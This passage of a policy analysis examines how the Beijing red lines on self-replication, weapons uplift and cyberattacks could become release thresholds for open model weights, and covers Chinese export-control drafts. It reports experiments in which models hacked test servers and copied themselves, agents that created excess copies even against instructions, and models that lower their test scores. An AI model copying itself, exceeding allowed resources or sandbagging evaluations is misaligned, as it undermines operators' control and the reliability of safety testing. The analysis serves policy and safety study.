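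In May 2026, the research group Palisade published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test combining the steps. The researchers told each model to break into a test server with a planted security flaw, copy a set of weights and the supporting software onto it, and start the copy. The model had to find the flaw and the login details itself. Three of four open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The most successful, with 27 billion weights, did so in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave this model one instruction on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies spread to Finland and India in less than three hours.

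Closed models improved quickly at the same task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33%. These results are weaker evidence than the open models' that a model crossed the Beijing line, because the closed models had no access to their own weights and the researchers had them install one of the Qwen models instead. The line covers exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Claude Opus 4.6 made neither, since the Qwen model it installed had succeeded at the task only 19% of the time.

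The percentages also leave out runs in which a model refused. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. For a closed model, it overstates what an ordinary user could do. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs and succeeded in 12, or 15% of the total.

In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring would make the results look less frightening. He argued that a model's files are so large that sending them through a company's network would attract attention each time. He also pointed out that malicious software has copied itself between machines for decades.

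Air and colleagues concede that their servers had a single easy flaw and none of the usual defences. Each also had the expensive graphics processors that a model needs, which few internet-connected computers have. They think finding such machines would be the main obstacle for a system outside a test, but they didn't test whether a model could do it. They are less convinced that defenders would notice the copying. Companies that work with AI routinely move large model files, and a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder.

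The need for special hardware may not last. In October 2026, KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reported Anthropic's forecast, based on its own experiments, that small models might be only months away from being able to copy themselves on internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's view that such a system "would be challenging to shut down". If the forecast is right, the scarcity of suitable machines will no longer be a reason to dismiss the laboratory results.

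Air and colleagues trace how developers have meanwhile given less weight in their own rules to replication, the ability that the Beijing signatories put first on their list. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that didn't require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches. A finding that a model can replicate therefore no longer delays a release at either company.

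### Agents that copy themselves to finish a job

Most of these experiments measure whether a model can copy itself when told to. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which later co-hosted the 2025 IDAIS meeting, think this misses the source of the danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tests in which the task never mentions copying, so a model has to determine on its own that it needs a copy.

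*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed results from such tests. In one, a model running an overloaded online service had to bring the response time back below 50 milliseconds, using the ordinary tools that administrators use to start more copies of a service. Each model had ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5 72B both created copies and fixed the problem every time, so a test of ability would give them the same score. But Claude created 20 copies in all, two per trial, which was what the job required, while Qwen created 66 and exceeded the requirement in every trial.

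Neither model had explicit approval to copy itself, so both crossed a line that forbids unapproved copying. This seems too strict in Claude's case, because the operator had asked it to fix the overload and given it the tools, and starting another copy is the usual fix. The operator had arguably approved implicitly, but the Beijing signatories wrote "explicit". A ban on the ability to copy would be stricter still, because it would cover any model that can use a common command for managing servers.

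In another version of the test, the instructions forbade the models from using more of the computer cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped creating copies, and OpenAI's o4-mini created them in 20% of trials, down from 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 still created copies in every trial, and one Qwen model did so in 90% of trials. If the red line is read as a ban on acts, these copies violate it most clearly, because they used extra resources that the instructions had forbidden. However, the models had conflicting instructions, and the copies stayed inside the operator's cluster, where the operator could delete them.

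Zhang and colleagues in Shanghai tested 21 models and conclude that more than half have a pronounced tendency to replicate uncontrollably under pressure. The UK AI Security Institute, publishing three months later, had not seen a model try to replicate spontaneously. These findings don't really conflict, because the two teams used "self-replication" to mean different things. The institute looked for steps towards an escape across the internet, while Zhang's team counted extra copies of a service in a cluster.

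### Models that help to build their successors

The replication line also covers improvement, including creating new AI systems at least as capable as the old one. Suppose a developer uses a model to write training code, run experiments and prepare data for the next model, while engineers choose the goals and check the work. If the line bans acts, the model has not crossed it, because the engineers have approved the project and are helping with it.

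The case becomes harder to judge as the model does more of the work. Engineers might eventually only sign off each stage, which would give approval but hardly any assistance. The signatories required both, but did not say how much assistance is enough. A developer could have a person sign off every decision and claim to comply, and a critic could reply that the assistance had become a formality.

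Under a ban on the ability to build a successor, a tester would have to let the model try to build one without the engineers' help. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, but it treats the two as separate areas of risk. They call for different evidence, because copying existing weights takes an hour or so, while training a stronger model takes enormous computing power. A release threshold would probably have to separate them too, although the Beijing signatories put both into one sentence.

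### What "substantially increase" leaves open

The weapons line forbids AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". To test whether a system crosses it, researchers need to know what they are comparing the system with, who is using it, what those users are trying to do, and how large an increase counts as substantial.

The comparison could be with a web search, a textbook or an older AI model, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose each new model makes its users 20% more successful than the model before it. No single model looks like a substantial increase over its predecessor, but after four models users are about twice as successful as they were at the start (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07). A comparison with a fixed starting point would show this increase.

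The same choice affects decisions about releasing weights. If one company has already published a dangerous model, a rival can argue that publishing an equally dangerous one adds nothing to what people can download. The rival is right if the baseline is the tools already available, but both models are equally dangerous if the baseline is a world without them. Two governments using different baselines could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model.

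"Actors" could mean anyone from a beginner to a state weapons programme. A beginner has the most to learn but may not notice when the model is wrong. A trained biologist can spot bad advice and ask better questions, so may gain more from the same model. A state programme already employs experts and may gain little, although even a small gain could do more harm.

"Design" is also ambiguous. Planning an experiment on paper is much easier than carrying it out, and AI systems have shown more benefit at the planning stage. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without specialist training to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher for those who used leading AI models than for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

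How much odds 4.7 times higher raise the chance of success depends on how well people do without AI. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, about 34% of the AI group would have done so, more than three times as many. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the figure would be about 82%, or 1.6 times as many. Either way the AI helped, and someone who takes "design" to mean planning and counts beginners as actors could reasonably say that these models substantially increased a relevant ability, though anyone who thinks the line concerns usable weapons would want laboratory results.

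### The laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience, to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off.

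The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks mimicked the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a type of virus common in gene therapy. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but it is very uncertain because so few people succeeded (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

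Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps into which the researchers divided the work. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, which they had not planned before the trial, the researchers estimated that AI makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

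If "substantially" meant twofold, the AI group's success rate would have had to be 13.2%, double the internet group's 6.6%. That would have been about ten successes, but the AI group had four. The intervals for both the main result and the combined estimate include 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so the trial can neither confirm nor rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of roughly this size. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

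The combined estimate also gives a rough probability of a crossing under different definitions, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| If "substantially" meant success at least | Approximate chance that the models of mid-2025 crossed the line |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times as likely | 63% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| 2 times as likely | 13% |
| 3 times as likely | 1% |

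On the same data, a crossing of the red line is more likely than not under the loosest definition and almost ruled out under the strictest. The Beijing signatories gave no number, so nobody can say which row applies.

The trial had so little statistical power because almost everyone expected participants to succeed more often than they did. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both forecasts implied that AI would more than double the success rate, and both were far too high for either group.

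The result doesn't establish a limit on what AI can do. Many participants used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. The models also often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, which later models may handle better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. However, a real attacker might find the work harder than the participants did, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock and never had to join the separate tasks into one project.

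The researchers found no sign that people who used the models more did better at growing cells. But the UK AI Security Institute reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Differences in participants, tasks or models may explain the conflicting results. Neither result shows that heavier use causes success, because people chose how much to use the models.

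### What developers concluded about their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose safeguards for their models without waiting for a conclusive trial. In July 2025 OpenAI began, as a precaution, to treat its strongest new models as "High" in biology, a level at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It had no definite evidence that the models could help that much. The definition compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays fixed as AI improves.

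OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as "High" when it released the model in August 2025. The model became available to participants in the Boston trial the same day, but the AI group finished no more of the core work than the internet group. This result is compatible with OpenAI's decision, because weak evidence is not enough either to safely assume that the model is below the threshold or to show convincingly that it has an effect.

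Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones that could be far more destructive. In 2026 the company judged that its strongest models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The Beijing signatories made no such distinction. Their line would seem to rule out any model that significantly helps people make a known weapon, including models at CB-1. Yet Anthropic's rules allow it to offer such models to customers with safeguards. The company treats the danger as something it can manage by controlling access, which it could no longer do if it published the weights.

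### Which line is closer to a usable test

The replication line is closer. A tester can see whether a second copy is running and answering questions, and can repeat the experiment many times in a few days. Palisade's team ran more than a thousand trials and published the set-up. A laboratory trial of the weapons line took 153 participants and eight weeks, and its results came out six months after it ended. Open models trail closed ones by about half a year or less, so the weights of comparable models could be available for download by the time such results appear.

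That advantage holds only for the ability to copy, and only after someone has specified the conditions. Until then, laboratories could report their results honestly and still disagree. One could give a model a prepared machine, as the Fudan researchers did, and conclude that open-weight models crossed the line in 2024. Another could require a model to find its own computer and avoid detection, and conclude that none had crossed it by the end of 2025. A third could count only unapproved copies, and would have to decide whether an extra copy of an overloaded service is a dangerous act or routine maintenance.

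Two laboratories could agree on what every word of the weapons line means and still draw different conclusions from the same trial, if they disagreed about who has to prove what. IDAIS put the burden on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a line. If the threshold were a doubling, the Boston trial would count against the models by that standard, because it can't rule one out. A laboratory that followed the usual scientific convention would start by assuming no effect and report that it had found no crossing.

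## What must be added to turn a red line into a release threshold

According to the Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. To apply that line, a developer who wants to publish a model's weights needs to know which test to run, what score is too high, and what to do with a model that reaches that score. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* says risk thresholds are meant to define "a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible", but the Beijing statement doesn't give one.

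They did not set a separate limit for published weights either. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, also from 2024, suggests that developers could add red lines to guide decisions about open-sourcing a system.

A usable release threshold has eight parts: the ability it covers, a test of that ability, a baseline for comparison, the effort testers must make, a safety margin, a consequence, someone who decides, and a review date. If any part is missing, two honest developers can treat the same model differently.

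### The ability, the test and the effort behind it

A release threshold has to name an ability narrow enough to test. Finding a flaw in a browser and taking over a company's network are both cyber skills, but a model can be better at one than the other. GLM-5.2, for example, was further behind closed models in the UK AI Security Institute's long simulated attack than on the institute's short tasks. The model would have reached a limit based on the short tasks earlier than one based on the long attack.

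The test also has to stay informative as models improve. Meserole (2026) heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In *The AI Security Landscape*, he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many public cyber tests were close to saturation, the point at which so many models score highly that the results no longer distinguish them. Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used set. He asked for tests based on realistic attacks and for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps human operators.

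Developers should commit to a test before they know the result. Otherwise a company whose model scores too high can find reasons to prefer another test. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes a remedy that experts discussed at a closed session in London in December 2025, in which developers would make tamper-proof commitments about a system's abilities and limits before deploying it.

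Elicitation, or bringing out all that a model can do, matters more for open weights than for closed models. A company that sells access can test its model as customers will use it, with the filters on, but one that publishes weights has to test what other people could turn the model into. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) considers it necessary to test a model after adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training to remove its safeguards and strengthen its harmful abilities. It also lists other alterations that testers should cover, such as merging the model with another or editing its weights directly.

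Little effort may be enough to undo a safeguard. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. An attacker needs even less skill if a professional team has already altered the model and posted the result. Removing safeguards also increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so a reassuring result for a small model may not hold for a larger one in the same family.

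The rule therefore has to set a budget for elicitation, including computing power, expert time and tools. A tester given a weekend will get a lower score from the same weights than one given three months, and that lower score shows only the minimum the model can do. Models can also lower their own scores. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release.

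### Margin, consequence, decision and review

Even a thorough test only measures what a model can do with the software available at the time, and other people keep improving that software after the weights are published. Tech Policy Press mentions a study in which a team of cooperating AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of cyber vulnerabilities. Gains on one test don't always carry over to another, but if this one applied to a test with a limit of 50%, a model that scored 12% at release would later score 51.6%. The publisher of open weights couldn't respond by restricting access, as the developer of a closed model could. The limit for publication should therefore be lower than the level at which testers expect harm. Tse and colleagues also argue for lower thresholds for open weights, though they don't say how much lower.

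The consequence of crossing the threshold could be a delay, staged access or a decision not to publish the weights. A delay helps only if defenders can use the time. Software companies can repair a browser flaw in weeks, so a delay makes sense for a model that finds such flaws. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen would still be dangerous after a few weeks, so the choice for a model that provides it is between vetted access and keeping the weights private, unless vaccines or other defences improve.

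The rule also has to name who decides, because a company deciding about its own model stands to lose customers if it withholds the weights. It needs a review date too, since the right limit may rise as defences improve or fall as attackers find new methods. Some changes call for a review before that date. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever a model's training data, tools or planned release method changes materially.

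### What a release adds, and how the limit can creep

The baseline is the most disputed part. Under the marginal-risk test, a developer asks what new weights would let people do that they can't already do with available models, software and information. Tse and colleagues regard the added risk as minimal if an open model only replicates abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. They would require the most intensive testing, with an outside audit, for a release stronger than the best closed models, and a simplified evaluation for one well behind them.

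This test prevents pointless restrictions. If thousands of people already have copies of an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one hardly reduces the danger, and it deprives users of whatever the new model does better.

But "available" could include closed models or only models that people can download. The second baseline is better for judging misuse, because it includes only what an attacker can use without the developer's permission. The developer of a closed model can block attack requests and close accounts. Lawfare reports a joint American and British evaluation that found the open-weight Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier. Measured against the closed frontier, the next open model could gain half a year's worth of ability and still count as adding nothing, even though it would add all of that ability to what people can download.

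The same comparison should apply to benefits. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a boon for defenders and, according to Axios, claims that GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high. These discoveries support publishing the weights only if defenders could not have made them through Z.ai's own service.

Critics object that the marginal-risk test lets the limit creep upward, because small gains from one model to the next add up. If a rule permits any release that raises the best downloadable model's success rate on an attack test by at most five percentage points, eight releases can raise the rate from 10% to 50% without anyone deciding that 50% is acceptable. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound this way and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

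One careless publisher can speed up the process, because its model becomes part of everyone else's baseline. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises a release judgement for resting on "a moving target", being tied to internal frameworks and lacking outside oversight. It reports that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

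A fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's biology threshold, would stop the accepted risk from creeping up. Regulators could also set a ceiling that no release may exceed, whatever else is available, and use the marginal-risk test only below it. If one developer exceeded the ceiling anyway, others would have to withhold models that add little to the danger, and would press for an exception. Regulators should state in advance whether they will grant one, because otherwise the first developer to break the rule effectively changes it for everyone.

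### The Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines

The most developed Chinese attempt to supply these parts is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in July 2025. It has red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. The yellow line appeared earlier in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the roadmap behind the laboratory's safety research. Yellow lines work like the early-warning threshold that the Venice signatories proposed three months before that paper.

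*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how the first version works for biology. The red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the tests include two published benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Crossing it can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. This supplies an ability, a test and a consequence. The test is the weakest of the three because benchmark scores are a poor guide to what people can do with a model's help, as the Boston laboratory trial suggests.

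The laboratory applied this version in July 2025 and found that no model had crossed a red line. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Because the testers needed harder tests, version 1.5 of the report, from February 2026, added 17 difficult cyberattack scenarios. In August, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold" on the organisation's separate monitoring platform.

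The laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. Many of its safeguards, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests, work only while the developer controls access. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore wrote a companion for open weights, which Tse and colleagues published in November. It keeps the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 and sorts models into three zones:

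- Green: the developer publishes the weights, provided that even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk.
- Yellow: the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first.
- Red: the developer suspends the release until a new evaluation.

The red zone has the form of a release threshold, but the companion gives no score that would put a model in it. Tse and colleagues want developers to make a "holistic judgment", weighing the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which they might run it against society's capacity to withstand the harm. They expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending partly on how much risk each will tolerate.

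Counting society's defences makes sense for a product sold in one country, since a model might be tolerable where hospitals patch their software quickly but dangerous where they don't. But anyone can download published weights, so a developer who counts these defences would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. They report that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. The example is useful but not independent, since Z.ai helped write the companion. Tse and colleagues also don't state what result would have made Z.ai keep the weights private.

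They also exclude loss of control from the risks that the companion identifies, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The self-replication experiments give some reason to doubt this, because a model whose weights are public doesn't have to steal them to copy itself, but they don't prove that open models are more likely to escape control.

### What four American companies' frameworks mean for weights

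*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with frameworks of this kind. The companies revise them often. The 2025 versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI deal mainly with models that stay on the developer's own servers.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both call for stronger protection against theft of a model's weights once it reaches certain capability levels. Neither sets a separate level for publishing the weights, but a company that must protect them from theft can hardly publish them. This constraint is theoretical for Anthropic, which doesn't publish Claude's weights, but matters more to Google, which publishes the weights of its Gemma models.

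Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment. Most safeguards don't survive the publication of weights, so this requirement should usually rule out open release. OpenAI followed this logic with gpt-oss, which stayed below "High" in its tests. It also compared the versions it had trained for harmful tasks with other open and closed models, combining a fixed limit with a marginal-risk test. But a rival's conduct can move the limit, because the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a "High" model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

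Meta's Frontier AI Framework is the closest of the four to a release threshold, because Meta wrote it while it was publishing the weights of its main models. Under the framework, Meta doesn't release a model that would give significant uplift towards a catastrophic attack unless it can reduce the risk. It stops developing a model that would "uniquely" enable such an attack if it can't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this a test of marginal risk, because a model can't uniquely enable what another model already makes possible. But when Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against the framework. Özcan and colleagues point out that the framework didn't commit Meta to publish one.

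| Framework | Provision that affects weights | Consequence for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | Three zones, judged partly on maliciously altered versions | Publish, stage or suspend |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "High" models need safeguards before deployment | Usually rules it out, by implication |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Stronger protection against theft at higher capability levels | Rules it out at those levels, by implication |
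| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Stronger protection against theft at higher capability levels | Rules it out at those levels, by implication |
| Meta, 2025 | Models with significant uplift count as "high" risk | No release until Meta reduces the risk |

All five leave the final decision to the developer. None sets a pass mark on a named public test, so an outsider can't tell from a model's published scores whether its weights should stay private.

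### A draft rule for cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network can supply such a number. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May a later version completed it in 6 of 10. Anthropic keeps the weights of both versions private, but a regulator could ask what should have happened if the company had wanted to publish them.

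Suppose the rule were "withhold the weights if the completion rate is 50% or more". Ten runs of each version are too few to be sure that the April version, at 30%, passes or that the May version, at 60%, fails. The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) are about 11% to 60% for the April version and 31% to 83% for the May version, so both include 50%. The two versions may not differ in ability. If both had a true rate of about 50%, a gap at least this large would still appear about 26% of the time.

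More runs would reduce the margin of error, which is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true completion rate and n the number of runs. Testers need about 92 runs for a margin of ten percentage points at a true rate of 60% (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1²). At the institute's estimate of about $85 a run for two closed Anthropic models, that would cost around $7,800, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

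The extra runs would prevent many mistakes. With ten runs, a model with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of scoring below 50%, so that the rule wrongly leaves it out. A model with a true rate of 40% has a 37% chance of scoring at least 50%, so that the rule wrongly includes it. With 92 runs, these chances fall to about 2% and 3%.

More runs can't show whether a model is above or below 50% if its true rate is very close to that figure, so the rule has to state who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the rate is below 50%, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 50%. With ten runs, the developer could then publish only if the model completed the attack at most once. If a regulator must show that the rate is above 50%, it could stop publication only after nine or ten completions. For any result from two to eight, including both Mythos results, the decision would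 depend on who bears the burden of proof. With 92 runs, that range would shrink to 37 to 55 completions, or about 40% to 60%.

The 50% limit is also hard to defend because, as with self-replication, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. To keep the chance of at least one success in ten attempts below 50%, regulators would have to set the limit at about 7% per run. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since a model may fail at the same step each time, and defenders who notice the first attempt may block the next.

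Under a fuller rule, outside testers might retrain the model with a fixed budget, give it the best available tools, and run the attack 100 times. The developer could release the weights only if the whole 95% interval for the success rate fell below 20%, which means at most 12 completed attacks. A regulator would decide from the testers' report, and the limit would lapse after six months unless the regulator renewed it. The 20% limit is illustrative, chosen because it gives an attacker a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Six months is about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

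This version has all eight parts. Its baseline is a fixed ceiling, so it can't creep, and the gap between 20% and 50% is its safety margin. It still covers only part of the Beijing line, because a simulated network has no customers or patients, so the test can't show whether a real attack would cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

### What scientists can settle and what governments must choose

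Scientists can settle much of the wording of such a rule. They can study how closely the simulated network resembles real ones, how much the score rises with further training, and how many runs the test needs. They can also test whether a model fails at random or always at the same step, which determines how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Chinese and American laboratories could do this work separately and compare results, even if their governments disagreed on other matters.

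No experiment can show that the limit should be 20% rather than 10% or 40%. The experts at the London session found it similarly hard to set a threshold that wasn't arbitrary for AI systems that improve other AI systems, because such improvement is continuous. Completion rates also rise with no obvious cutoff. Scientists can estimate the harm to expect at each level, but someone has to decide how much harm to accept in return for the benefits of open weights.

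That decision belongs to governments because the harm falls on people who have no say in a company's release. If someone uses a published model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer more than the publisher. If a government keeps the weights private, it may protect the hospital but deprive researchers and small companies of a cheap model they could run themselves. Governments also have to decide who pays for the damage. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model for harmful purposes.

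A government can also accept a risk by doing nothing. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* describes what China gains from open models, including the spread of Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and concludes from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials in Beijing didn't consider these models an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable, though officials may not have assessed every model before its release. With a written threshold, outsiders would not have to guess which risks the government accepts. But any government that sets a threshold also accepts the risk for people in other countries, who have no part in the decision and can be attacked with the same weights.

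## The release rules China and the United States have now

As of December 2026, neither China nor the United States has a rule that keeps a model's weights private once the model reaches a measured level of danger. China has proposed export licences for its strongest models, but plans to issue them automatically to companies that publish their weights. The United States tests models before deployment if their developers agree, and for a few weeks in the summer it barred foreigners from two families of Anthropic's models. A few of the Chinese criteria resemble the scientists' red line on cyberattacks, but most of the others measure how large, popular or valuable a model is.

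### The Chinese draft of 16 October

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that countries should encourage open source and that AI had to stay under control. Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai the same month. The policy that followed in October reflects both aims.

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts (商务部, 2026, Announcement 48). Companies can't export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

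The ministry gave safety as its first reason. Its spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use some of these technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua). The spokesperson also said that controls would help keep AI under human control. The first concern appears in the IDAIS statement from London, and the second in the one from Oxford. The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

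Others see commercial and strategic motives. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), thought the proposal was "more than routine maintenance" because it covered industries in which China has a growing lead. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, points out that in recent years the ministry has mainly used the catalogue for technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing. It describes the controls on the strongest models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber tools and training data as mainly protecting state security.

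The new bans and licences are not yet in force. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the bans and licences as a proposal. But one part took effect on 16 October, and until the revised catalogue is in force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. The duty applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases.

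Companies have to judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The registration form records who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a register, and thinks the government wants to use the information to decide what to license.

### Which models would need a licence

The announcement itself contains no thresholds for AI models. They are in an annex, and reports of what it requires differ. According to The Straits Times, which carried a Bloomberg report, the restriction covers models that were trained on "important data" and also either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Important data is a Chinese legal category, broadly defined as information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. (A model's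 parameters are mostly its weights, so the number of parameters is a measure of its size.)

Lawyers who analysed the proposal read it differently. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists models trained on important data separately from models that meet a technical threshold. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, who worked from the annex, also treat the data condition as a separate entry with its own exceptions. ChinaTalk gives the technical thresholds without a data condition. The agreement among these three sources makes the lawyers' reading much more likely to be right.

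On that reading, a model's core technology needs an export licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication);
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, the source code, the design, and the methods for training the model or running it faster. A model trained on important data needs a licence even if it is small. The draft bans the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class.

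A company that trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters entirely on public web pages would need a licence under the lawyers' reading but not under Bloomberg's. The same is true of a company that trained a 30-billion-parameter model outside the top ten on confidential maps of the electricity grid, if the government classes those maps as important data.

There are two exceptions for important data. One covers data that the public can lawfully obtain. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, and the company must also take security measures, prevent the model from reproducing the data, and show that the data did not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned. The permitted amount grows with the training set, so a company training a model on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) could include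 30 billion tokens of important data, enough for a great many sensitive documents. The technical thresholds still apply under both exceptions.

### A model that is large but cheap to train

The size and computation thresholds can give opposite results for the same model. Many Chinese companies use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model is active for each token. This saves computation, which matters in China because American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips.

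Researchers estimate the computation for training by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens and then by 6. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them per token, trained on 30 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

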